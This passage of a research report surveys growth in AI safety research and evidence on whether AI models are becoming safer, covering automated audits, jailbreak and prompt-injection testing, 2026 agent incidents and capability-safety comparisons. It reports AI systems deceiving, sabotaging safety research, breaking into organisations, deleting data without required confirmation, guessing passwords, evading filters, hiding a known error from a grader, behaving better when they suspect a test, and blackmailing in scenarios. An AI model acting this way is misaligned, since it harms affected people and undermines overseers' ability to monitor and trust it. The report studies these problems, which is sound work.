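Growth in the total is a poor guide to the subfields that worry many safety researchers most. Papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biological risk make up 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 4.3% of those at the three conferences. This gap is partly due to dates, because the three-conference count includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its papers. Some of it must also come from how the models sorted papers into categories.

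Much safety research appears only in reports, preprints, workshops or blog posts, which neither paper count includes. The AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which all specialise in testing models, have 100 FTEs between them in McAleese's table, a sixth of all technical staff. Yet tests for dangerous capabilities account for only 2.4% of the three-conference safety papers.

The mix of subjects has also changed. According to Silva and Oduro, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to less than 1%, but the number of papers rose slightly, from six of 34 in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Its share fell because other research grew, at least at these conferences.

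In the three-conference count, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The counts may differ because Silva and Oduro treat attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and count attacks as safety research only when they target language models or AI agents.

### Why papers grew faster than the workforce

Safety papers at the three conferences increased from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, a 15.5-fold increase, while McAleese's figure for technical FTEs doubled. The ratio rose from about one paper for every six FTEs to five papers for every four.

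Some of this growth came from the conferences accepting 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If safety had kept its 1% share, it would have had about 118 papers in 2025. The rest of the growth came from safety's share, which rose 6.3-fold (2.45 × 6.3 ≈ 15.5). The 2022 count is also very small. If the language model missed another 48 safety papers from 2022 and none from 2025, the growth would be less than eightfold. Even then, the number of papers would have grown nearly four times as much as staff.

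Most of the increase in safety papers between 2019 and 2026 seems to come from people outside the safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had authors or funding from an organisation on a list of known safety groups, training programmes and funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did. Papers without such backing rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for 85% of the increase. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167.

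Author numbers support the same conclusion. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had published on safety but not on ethics across twelve conferences since 2020, 87% of whom appeared on only one paper. Their definition is broad, as Silva and Oduro's comparison showed, but even a quarter of these people would be about four times McAleese's 604 FTEs. Many of them were presumably students or co-authors who worked on safety for a few months. A head count of safety organisations leaves them out, while an author count gives each of them the same weight as someone who has worked only on safety for six years.

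Researchers may also have relabelled work they would have done anyway. Both narrow counts rely on titles and abstracts, so presenting a paper differently can get it counted as safety. But the share of papers that passed Silva and Oduro's first screening and the share that survived the second rose in parallel. If people were only adding a sentence about safety to unrelated papers, the first screening should have picked up more and more papers that the second rejected. Ethics papers also kept a share of 5–7% throughout, so safety didn't grow by absorbing them. However, these checks can't detect relabelling when an author rewrites the whole abstract.

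Relabelling is also hard to separate from real changes of subject. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a researcher who switches from tricking image classifiers to tricking chatbots has moved from writing reliability papers to writing safety papers. The skills may be much the same, but the newer work does address how chatbots resist misuse, so it is fair to count it as additional safety work.

Higher output per person may explain some of the difference but can't explain all of it, because each FTE would have to publish nearly eight times as much as three years earlier. Papers with backing from the known organisations rose thirtyfold between 2019 and 2026, while a workforce growing by 21% a year would have less than quadrupled. But "backing" includes research grants. The funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, and McAleese's table may not include university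 researchers who hold its grants. Safety organisations may also have begun to submit to conferences the kind of work they would once have put in a blog post.

Some evidence suggests that output per person has not risen much. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) cites earlier research which found that computer science papers have more authors every year. If five people write a paper that three would have written before, each person's name can appear on more papers without anyone getting more done. AI assistants raise output per person, but they were much weaker for most of this period than they are now.

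Research effort has probably grown considerably more than the head count but considerably less than the number of papers. Outsiders did add work, but a student's single paper takes a small fraction of the work of a full-time career.

### Money and newcomers

Funding has recently grown faster than staff. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

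Other funders are expanding as well. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, so the field is becoming somewhat less dependent on a single donor. The 2026 total is uncertain because it includes some targets and best guesses, such as $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of the safety grants it described in June. Some money also appears twice because one funder gives it to another, but the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

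Tripling the money doesn't necessarily triple the research, because many grants run for several years and organisations need time to hire. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, although McAleese's table lists it with 10 FTEs. At that size, it would have more than $3.5 million a year per FTE. FAR.AI, with 15 FTEs in the same table, reports more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Such organisations can hire many more people, but they can also buy computing power or pay higher salaries, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider both.

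Higher salaries alone don't add research effort, so Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by wages. If a field's budget triples while its salaries rise by half, it can pay for only twice as much work. If the higher salaries attract better researchers, the field may still make more progress, but that gain counts as higher productivity.

Money is no longer the main constraint for some of the field. Coefficient Giving says the main obstacle to doing more is its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Small projects can still struggle to get funding. In 2026, Manifund hosted an open $1 million round that drew 581 applications and funded 33.

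Many people want to join the field. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is unusually prestigious, and other programmes probably place a smaller share.

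If even half of the 2026 fellows found safety jobs, the field would roughly double in a year. That seems unlikely, because organisations lack senior researchers who could supervise them. This shortage has made employers very selective, so they look for people who can contribute without much guidance. It is also a reason to expect λ in the Jones equation to be below 1, because when a team has one experienced researcher, the tenth junior colleague will get less of that researcher's attention than the second did, and will probably contribute less.

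### Safety research compared with capability research

Whether safety research is catching up with capability research depends on whether one counts people or papers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or nearly 80% a year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled. One reader of McAleese's count combined these figures with the growth of machine learning papers and guessed that capability research grows by 30–40% a year. If safety research grows by 21% a year, it is falling behind, and with capability research growing at 35%, the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers would double about every six years.

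The share of conference papers about safety rose from one in 300 in 2019 to one in 12 in 2026.

Neither comparison is very good. The company figures include salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers, while the 21% figure excludes hiring within safety organisations. The conferences include a lot of research that does little to make the most advanced models more capable, and companies have commercial reasons not to publish their best capability research. The two trends are also compatible, because dedicated safety staff can shrink relative to the AI companies while safety becomes more popular among other researchers. The large share of papers from outside the safety organisations suggests this has happened.

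### From effort to progress

These measures of research effort differ enough to change any estimate of how much that effort achieves. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of *total* effort produces the same amount of progress. Measured in people, with 21% annual growth, total effort doubled less than once between 2022 and 2025. Measured in papers at the three conferences, it grew from 114 to 1,329, which is about three and a half doublings. Suppose that models became twice as safe in those years by some agreed measure. The progress per doubling of effort would then be about four times as large if effort is measured in people rather than papers.

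The number of papers also doesn't measure progress. The classifications record each paper's topic, not whether its method works outside the experiment or whether any developer adopted it. In Silva and Oduro's count, 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and fewer than 1% use evidence from AI systems in use. About a fifth present attacks, which can be very useful, but mostly because they show that a problem remains unsolved. If one team publishes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and another breaks it a year later, the field has two more papers but still no working defence.

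## Whether AI models have become safer: measurements across generations

The numbers of researchers and papers show how much work goes into AI safety, but finding out whether models have become safer requires testing each new model in much the same way as the last. Two kinds of testing come close to this. Automated auditing measures how badly a model behaves when another AI tries to make it misbehave. Safeguard testing measures how long an expert needs to get a model to help with something its developer has forbidden.

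### How automated auditing works

In automated auditing, one AI model probes another for misaligned behaviour and a third scores the result. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. Anthropic has published its own auditing tool and describes the procedure in *Petri* (2025).

A researcher begins by writing a few sentences describing a situation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model under test (the target) gives investment advice for a wealth management firm. Its files include a notice that tomorrow the firm will instruct it to recommend risky investments to every client because these bring in higher fees. The researcher wants to know whether the target will try to prevent the change when it has no reason to think anyone can see what it does with the files.

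An AI model called the auditor then simulates the scenario. It writes the client files, plays the firm's partner, and invents the target's software tools and the results they return. If the target refuses or the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. Early versions of the auditor stopped trying too soon or pressured the target into misbehaving, so Anthropic had to keep rewriting its instructions.

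Finally, a judge model reads the transcript, picks out the important passages, and then scores the conversation on behaviours such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown. Petri comes with 36 of these behaviours. The researchers average the scores over all scenarios and read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

The averages are useful only for comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the judge scores every conversation for nearly every behaviour, so a chat about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Almost any model will do well on most of these scores. An average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 therefore doesn't show how often a model misbehaves, but if its predecessor averaged 1.8 on the same test, the newer model probably behaves better.

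### Audit scores since 2025

In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about the trend to write an internal Anthropic memo. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests and o3 lied frequently, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tasks. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were more deceptive than any earlier model, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release.

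Leike says the memo didn't age well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in the audits than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Google's and OpenAI's models improved at around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's first published run of Petri fits this account. It tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge, producing 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, and their scores for cooperating with misuse were half those of earlier Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 did less well, deceiving users at rates that Anthropic called concerning.

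The starting point makes the trend look somewhat stronger. Leike compares the later models with ones from a period he found alarming, so part of the improvement may have come from repairing damage that the new training had done. A series that began in 2023 might show less improvement.

The scores kept improving in 2026, though not with every release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, the best up to April. Mythos 5 then scored slightly worse. In July, Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

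Some behaviours did not improve even though the average did. Opus 5 ignored explicit restrictions about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one transcript, the instructions required fresh confirmation from the user before any deletion. Opus 5 treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports mixed results. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

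There is less evidence on other companies' models. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, reports about two-thirds fewer incidents of deleted data than with GPT-5.2-Codex, but mixed results on honesty. It concludes that, overall, GPT-5.5 is about as well aligned as the models before it.

The UK's AI Security Institute has independently tested several Claude models, and Anthropic reprints the institute's findings in the system card for Opus 5. In one test, the institute gave each model a transcript in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and recorded how often it actively continued the sabotage. The institute also checked how often a model's private reasoning did not match its output.

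| Model, in order of release | Carried on with the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Mythos 5, the newest model in the table in June, did much worse than earlier Claude models, but by late July Claude had its best result yet. The differences between the other four models are small, since 0.1% for Opus 5 means two transcripts out of 1,482. The test also covers only one kind of misbehaviour. But it shows that a single model can depart far from the trend, so developers can't assume the next one will be at least as safe as the last.

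### How long safeguards hold

Audits mostly measure what a model will do. Companies also add safeguards against misuse, such as separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. Experts at the AI Security Institute test these safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different harmful requests, and recording how long it takes to find one.

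The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert time for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

This is a large improvement in a short time, but two systems are too few to show a trend. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas, and the institute usually got past safeguards in other areas much more easily. Safeguards failed very quickly on some very recent systems and on models that anyone can download and modify. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Seven hours of work would discourage a casual attacker but not a determined group with the right skills.

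Developers also measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Anthropic tested how often these attacks succeeded against models using a web browser. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5, 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.7% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 was far more capable than Opus 4.8 but hardly more resistant, and Opus 5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5, which had come out less than a month earlier. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, the rate was below 0.1% for all four models.

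### Incidents and risk ratings in 2026

Despite the improving scores, developers' own agents took more serious unauthorised actions in 2026 than in any of the tests from the year before. In July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

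The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra can be used as evidence for either side. A model from a leading developer behaved worse than it should have, but tests found the problem before public release. Incident counts are ambiguous too, because they rise when companies run more agents, watch them more closely or publish more of what they find. Still, incidents provide some evidence of what agents do to real companies, which an audit of a simulated company can't show.

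Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a higher risk rating despite its better alignment, continuing a longer trend. In the summer of 2025, the company rated the risk from Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and its risk ratings have risen since then even as audit results have improved.

| Model | Result in the automated audit | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Well behind Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
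| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Best up to then | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Ahead of Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Best up to then | Low |

Anthropic had already raised its risk rating the last step, from "very low" to "low", in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so Opus 5.5 did not cause the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, repeated the new rating and attributed the change to the incidents the company had disclosed. Some of those incidents were months old by then, so the risk had been higher than Anthropic thought when it published the July rating, and the new rating partly corrects that estimate.

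Since the ratings are words, nobody can say how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one. Anthropic also changed the description of the risk it was rating. In July, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions make possible, and in September, the risk of catastrophic harm. Catastrophes are a small subset of significant harms, so the new wording should have lowered the rating, if anything.

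### How averages improve while the worst outcomes get worse

A model's average score can improve even as its worst behaviour gets worse. Suppose an older model scores 3 (mildly bad) in 50 of 1,000 test conversations and 1 (perfect) in the rest, for an average of 1.10. Its successor scores 10 (terrible) in five conversations and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.045. The successor has the better average because it misbehaves a tenth as often, even though its failures are much more severe.

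The judge's scores don't fully capture severity either. When Anthropic's safeguards detect a dangerous request to Opus 5, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The combined system did slightly worse in parts of the audit than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is more willing to help with things it shouldn't. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because the help Opus 4.8 can give is less dangerous. It explains that at such low scores, categories like chemical weapons mostly measure a model's willingness to help, not how useful the help would be. A new model that is slightly less willing to help an attacker but much more useful when it does would therefore score better and still be more dangerous.

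A test can also miss rare behaviour entirely. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. In one case, an early version accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. If a behaviour occurred at random in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an audit of 3,200 conversations would have only a 27% chance of containing an example. The audit does better than this because the auditor deliberately creates tempting situations, but either the researchers or the auditor must first come up with those situations.

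Large groups of agents are an obvious gap in these measurements. Before publishing its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal discussions. One of the resulting criticisms was that the audit hardly covered several agents working together, and Anthropic plans to add this coverage. Testing a single agent could not have revealed that one of the Hugging Face attackers would continue partly because the others did.

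In the cases that Anthropic's monitoring found, Opus 5 was trying to finish the user's task, so none of this requires a model with hostile aims. A model that tries harder to complete its tasks may be more helpful in ordinary conversations and still do more damage in the rare one where it can finish only by breaking a rule.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can improve its score without becoming safer. Models are getting better at recognising tests. The AI Security Institute showed Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked which was which. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Mythos Preview 84%, Opus 4.8 86%, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 5 95%. Guessing would give 50%. Opus 5, which had the lowest sabotage rate, was also the best at spotting tests. The institute warns that it can't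 be confident the good results carry over to real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. In the institute's main sabotage test, Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. In Anthropic's audit, it did so less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Opus 5 may suspect tests less often, which would be good news, or it may still suspect them without writing it down.

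Some evidence suggests that a model can suspect it is being graded without saying so. Anthropic examined an early version of Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While checking expenses in one task, the model noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The tool's translations can be wrong, and Anthropic ran it mainly on transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the example doesn't show how common this is.

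It matters more whether the suspicion changes behaviour. Researchers can test this by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then repeating the audit. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the result of one such experiment: "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially going along with harmful instructions and misuse. Other tests changed little. So Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat better because it suspected a test, but the effect was too small to explain most of its good score.

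Leike answers this problem with similar work on Opus 4.5. His team found and removed a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of tests. The finished model was both much less aware of tests and much less misaligned, whereas it should have behaved worse if awareness had been responsible for the good scores. Leike concludes that awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the progress of 2025.

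This is good evidence for the Claude models he discusses, but it isn't a clean experiment, because other parts of the training may also have changed. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models, so his reply doesn't cover GPT-5.2 or the Google models in the same trend. It also predates all the models the AI Security Institute compared. A reassuring result for Opus 4.5 doesn't establish the same for a model that tells real transcripts from artificial ones 95% of the time. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

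Test designers can respond by making the tests more realistic. In the audit of Opus 5, many targets worked with real software on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. Another 163 scenarios continued from real work sessions that would have given a model a good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic has added a program to Petri that checks at every turn whether the auditor is acting realistically. Anthropic expects this to reduce unspoken awareness too, but has no concrete evidence yet of how much.

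### AI judges, self-assessment and changing tests

An AI judge may favour models from its own family, and Anthropic found slight evidence of this in some judges from the first Petri run. This bias can't explain why Opus 5 beat Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 was the judge. It matters more for comparisons between companies. If Leike's judge was a Claude model that favoured Claude, GPT-5.2 may really have been ahead of Opus 4.5.

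Judges also miss misbehavior. To test its audits, Anthropic had its auditors examine three models that were deliberate saboteurs. Anthropic reports that the automated auditor alone identified only one of them, and that a person who read some of the worst-scoring transcripts found the other two. Such a human check works best when the judge has ranked the right transcripts near the top. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* adds that using models to monitor other models works only because there has been little sign of scheming or collusion between them. If models started to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

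Most of the figures in these series come from developers testing their own models. The AI Security Institute's work is an important exception, but outside reviewers often have limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during that process.

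A developer that keeps fixing whatever its own audit finds will also improve its audit score faster than its models' behaviour. Leike says that automated auditing has guided Anthropic's efforts to fix misbehaviour. Anthropic tries to prevent its scores from overstating progress by keeping the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios of its tests separate from those it uses in training. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic decides what counts as bad behaviour in both testing and training.

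Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's test for overconfidence, which checks whether a model reads the instructions for an unfamiliar command before running it. But Anthropic's staff and outside users who tried the model complained that it made confident claims without support and then retracted them. Both findings can be correct, because the test covers one narrow situation and the complaints were about many others.

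Finally, the audit and its judge keep changing, so a score of 1.4 from April can't be compared directly with a score from September. The audit had about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview and about 1,600 for Opus 5. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. To address this, Anthropic runs some older models through each new version, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5, for example, faced the same scenarios and judge. This makes the ranking of models released close together fairly trustworthy, but the size of the improvement over a whole year much less so.

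Several versions of the audit and most of the outside tests provide strong evidence that Claude's average behaviour has improved since early 2025. The evidence is weaker for other developers' models, and weakest for the rare actions that could do the most damage. These measurements also don't show what caused the changes, because capability, training data and safety work all differ from one model to the next. Even the developer often can't tell. For example, Opus 5 mentioned less often than its predecessors that it was being tested, which reversed a trend, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

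## Whether safety improves with capability when safety work stays the same

The most direct test of whether capability itself makes models safer is to vary capability while keeping safety work the same. If the more capable models were safer, part of the problem would be getting easier without additional safety work.

Researchers have studied this by comparing existing models and by running experiments on models of different sizes. The comparisons cover many kinds of safety, but the models' developers did different amounts of safety work. Experiments can keep the safety method the same, but they usually use small models and test one narrow kind of safety.

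### How *Safetywashing* compared safety with capability

Later comparisons start from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which began by giving each model a single capability score. The researchers collected the models' results on twelve benchmarks (standard tests), covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that best captured the differences between models. This sum was the capability score, and for the 26 chat models in the study it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results.

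The researchers then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between safety and capability. A correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order on both measures, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means no relation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

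| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Judging everyday moral situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that an AI judge prefers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions (used in research on scalable oversight) | GPQA | 0.78 |
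| Coping with typos and reworded sentences | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
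| Lacking knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. The computing power used to train a model predicted most of these scores about as well as the capability score did.

Not every negative correlation means that more capable models behave worse. WMDP is a knowledge test with its scores reversed, so a model that knows more will score worse. A weak model may also seem to resist a jailbreak only because it can't produce a useful answer to the harmful request. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found the opposite pattern for attacks by AI models, which succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Sycophancy is a clearer case of behaviour that got worse, since any of these models could have disagreed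 with the user.

### Do these benchmarks measure safety?

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that the model is more truthful, even though it has only become more knowledgeable.

Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test for bias. In one half of BBQ, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of guessing from a stereotype. Scores on this half fell slightly with capability (−0.37). The other half mostly tests reading, because the text contains the answer, and scores on it rose with capability (0.77). BBQ's creators included the reading questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety.

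Sometimes one can show mathematically that a safety score partly measures capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always has 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, the first gets 0.05 and the second gets 0.24. The Brier score adds a penalty for bad calibration to a penalty for uncertainty, and the second penalty shrinks as a model gets more accurate. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while performance on a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

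A more hopeful reading is that part of safety does come with capability. A model with more accurate medical knowledge is less likely to repeat medical myths to a patient, even if no safety researcher helped. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that if a benchmark measures something worth having and scores on it rise with capability, larger models will probably bring the improvement anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain or get worse.

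These readings are compatible. A model that is more truthful only because it knows more doesn't count as safety progress, which is judged with capability held fixed, but it does leave researchers with less to do. How much less depends on whether the benchmark tests the danger people are worried about. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can tell truth from myth, but a model that can do this may still lie. GPQA tests whether a model can answer hard science questions, not whether people could check the answers.

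The chat models in this comparison had also received different kinds and amounts of safety training. Developers with the money to train capable models may have had more money for safety as well, which could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text and have not yet been trained to be honest or harmless. Among these models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA scores and −0.66 with sycophancy scores, where a higher score means less sycophancy. Differences in safety training can hardly explain either result. More capable models therefore seem better at avoiding misconceptions but also more likely to tell people what they want to hear.

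### Repetitions on newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest were far less capable than today's. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) made a similar comparison with models released in 2024 and 2025. Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak secrets, and 50 forbidden requests combined with known jailbreaks.

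Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). Capability was almost unrelated to safety against jailbreaks (0.08). After the researchers added about 20 models, the correlations rose to −0.16 and 0.34. Both changes are reassuring, but with so few models, they could be due to chance. More capable models in the original group were clearly better at completing customer service tasks (0.60), so the capability measure did have some predictive value.

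Correlations from a small group of models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Safety was more consistently related to a model's developer than to its capability. Among models with similar capability scores, some companies' models were much safer than others'. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in how models ranked on blackmail and leaking, and for more than half on jailbreaks. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), another safety benchmark, shows a similar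 spread, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

Comparing models from the same developer comes closer to holding safety work fixed, because those models probably share many training methods. Wang and colleagues found that within developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Neither is far from zero, though each developer contributed only a few models. This pattern suggests that something developers do differently has a large effect on safety. It could be safety research, but it could also be their choice of training data or how cautious they want their products to be.

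Other recent comparisons also found that capability is a poor guide to safety:

- *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a large public competition to attack AI agents. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the exceptions were so large that there was little or no consistent relation. Newer models weren't reliably harder to attack either.
- Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested whether models under pressure choose harmful tools, and describe this tendency as "largely decoupled" from general capability.
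- According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute likewise noticed that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same product line. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. The largest increases were 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. Safety training had presumably changed between versions too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. But if capability reliably made agents safer, something else, such as weaker safety training, would have to explain the four increases. In Anthropic's audits, by contrast, newer Claude models have mostly done better.

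Some dangers seem to grow with capability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds that removing an open model's safeguards adds more danger when the model is larger. AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) found that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### One defence, models of many sizes

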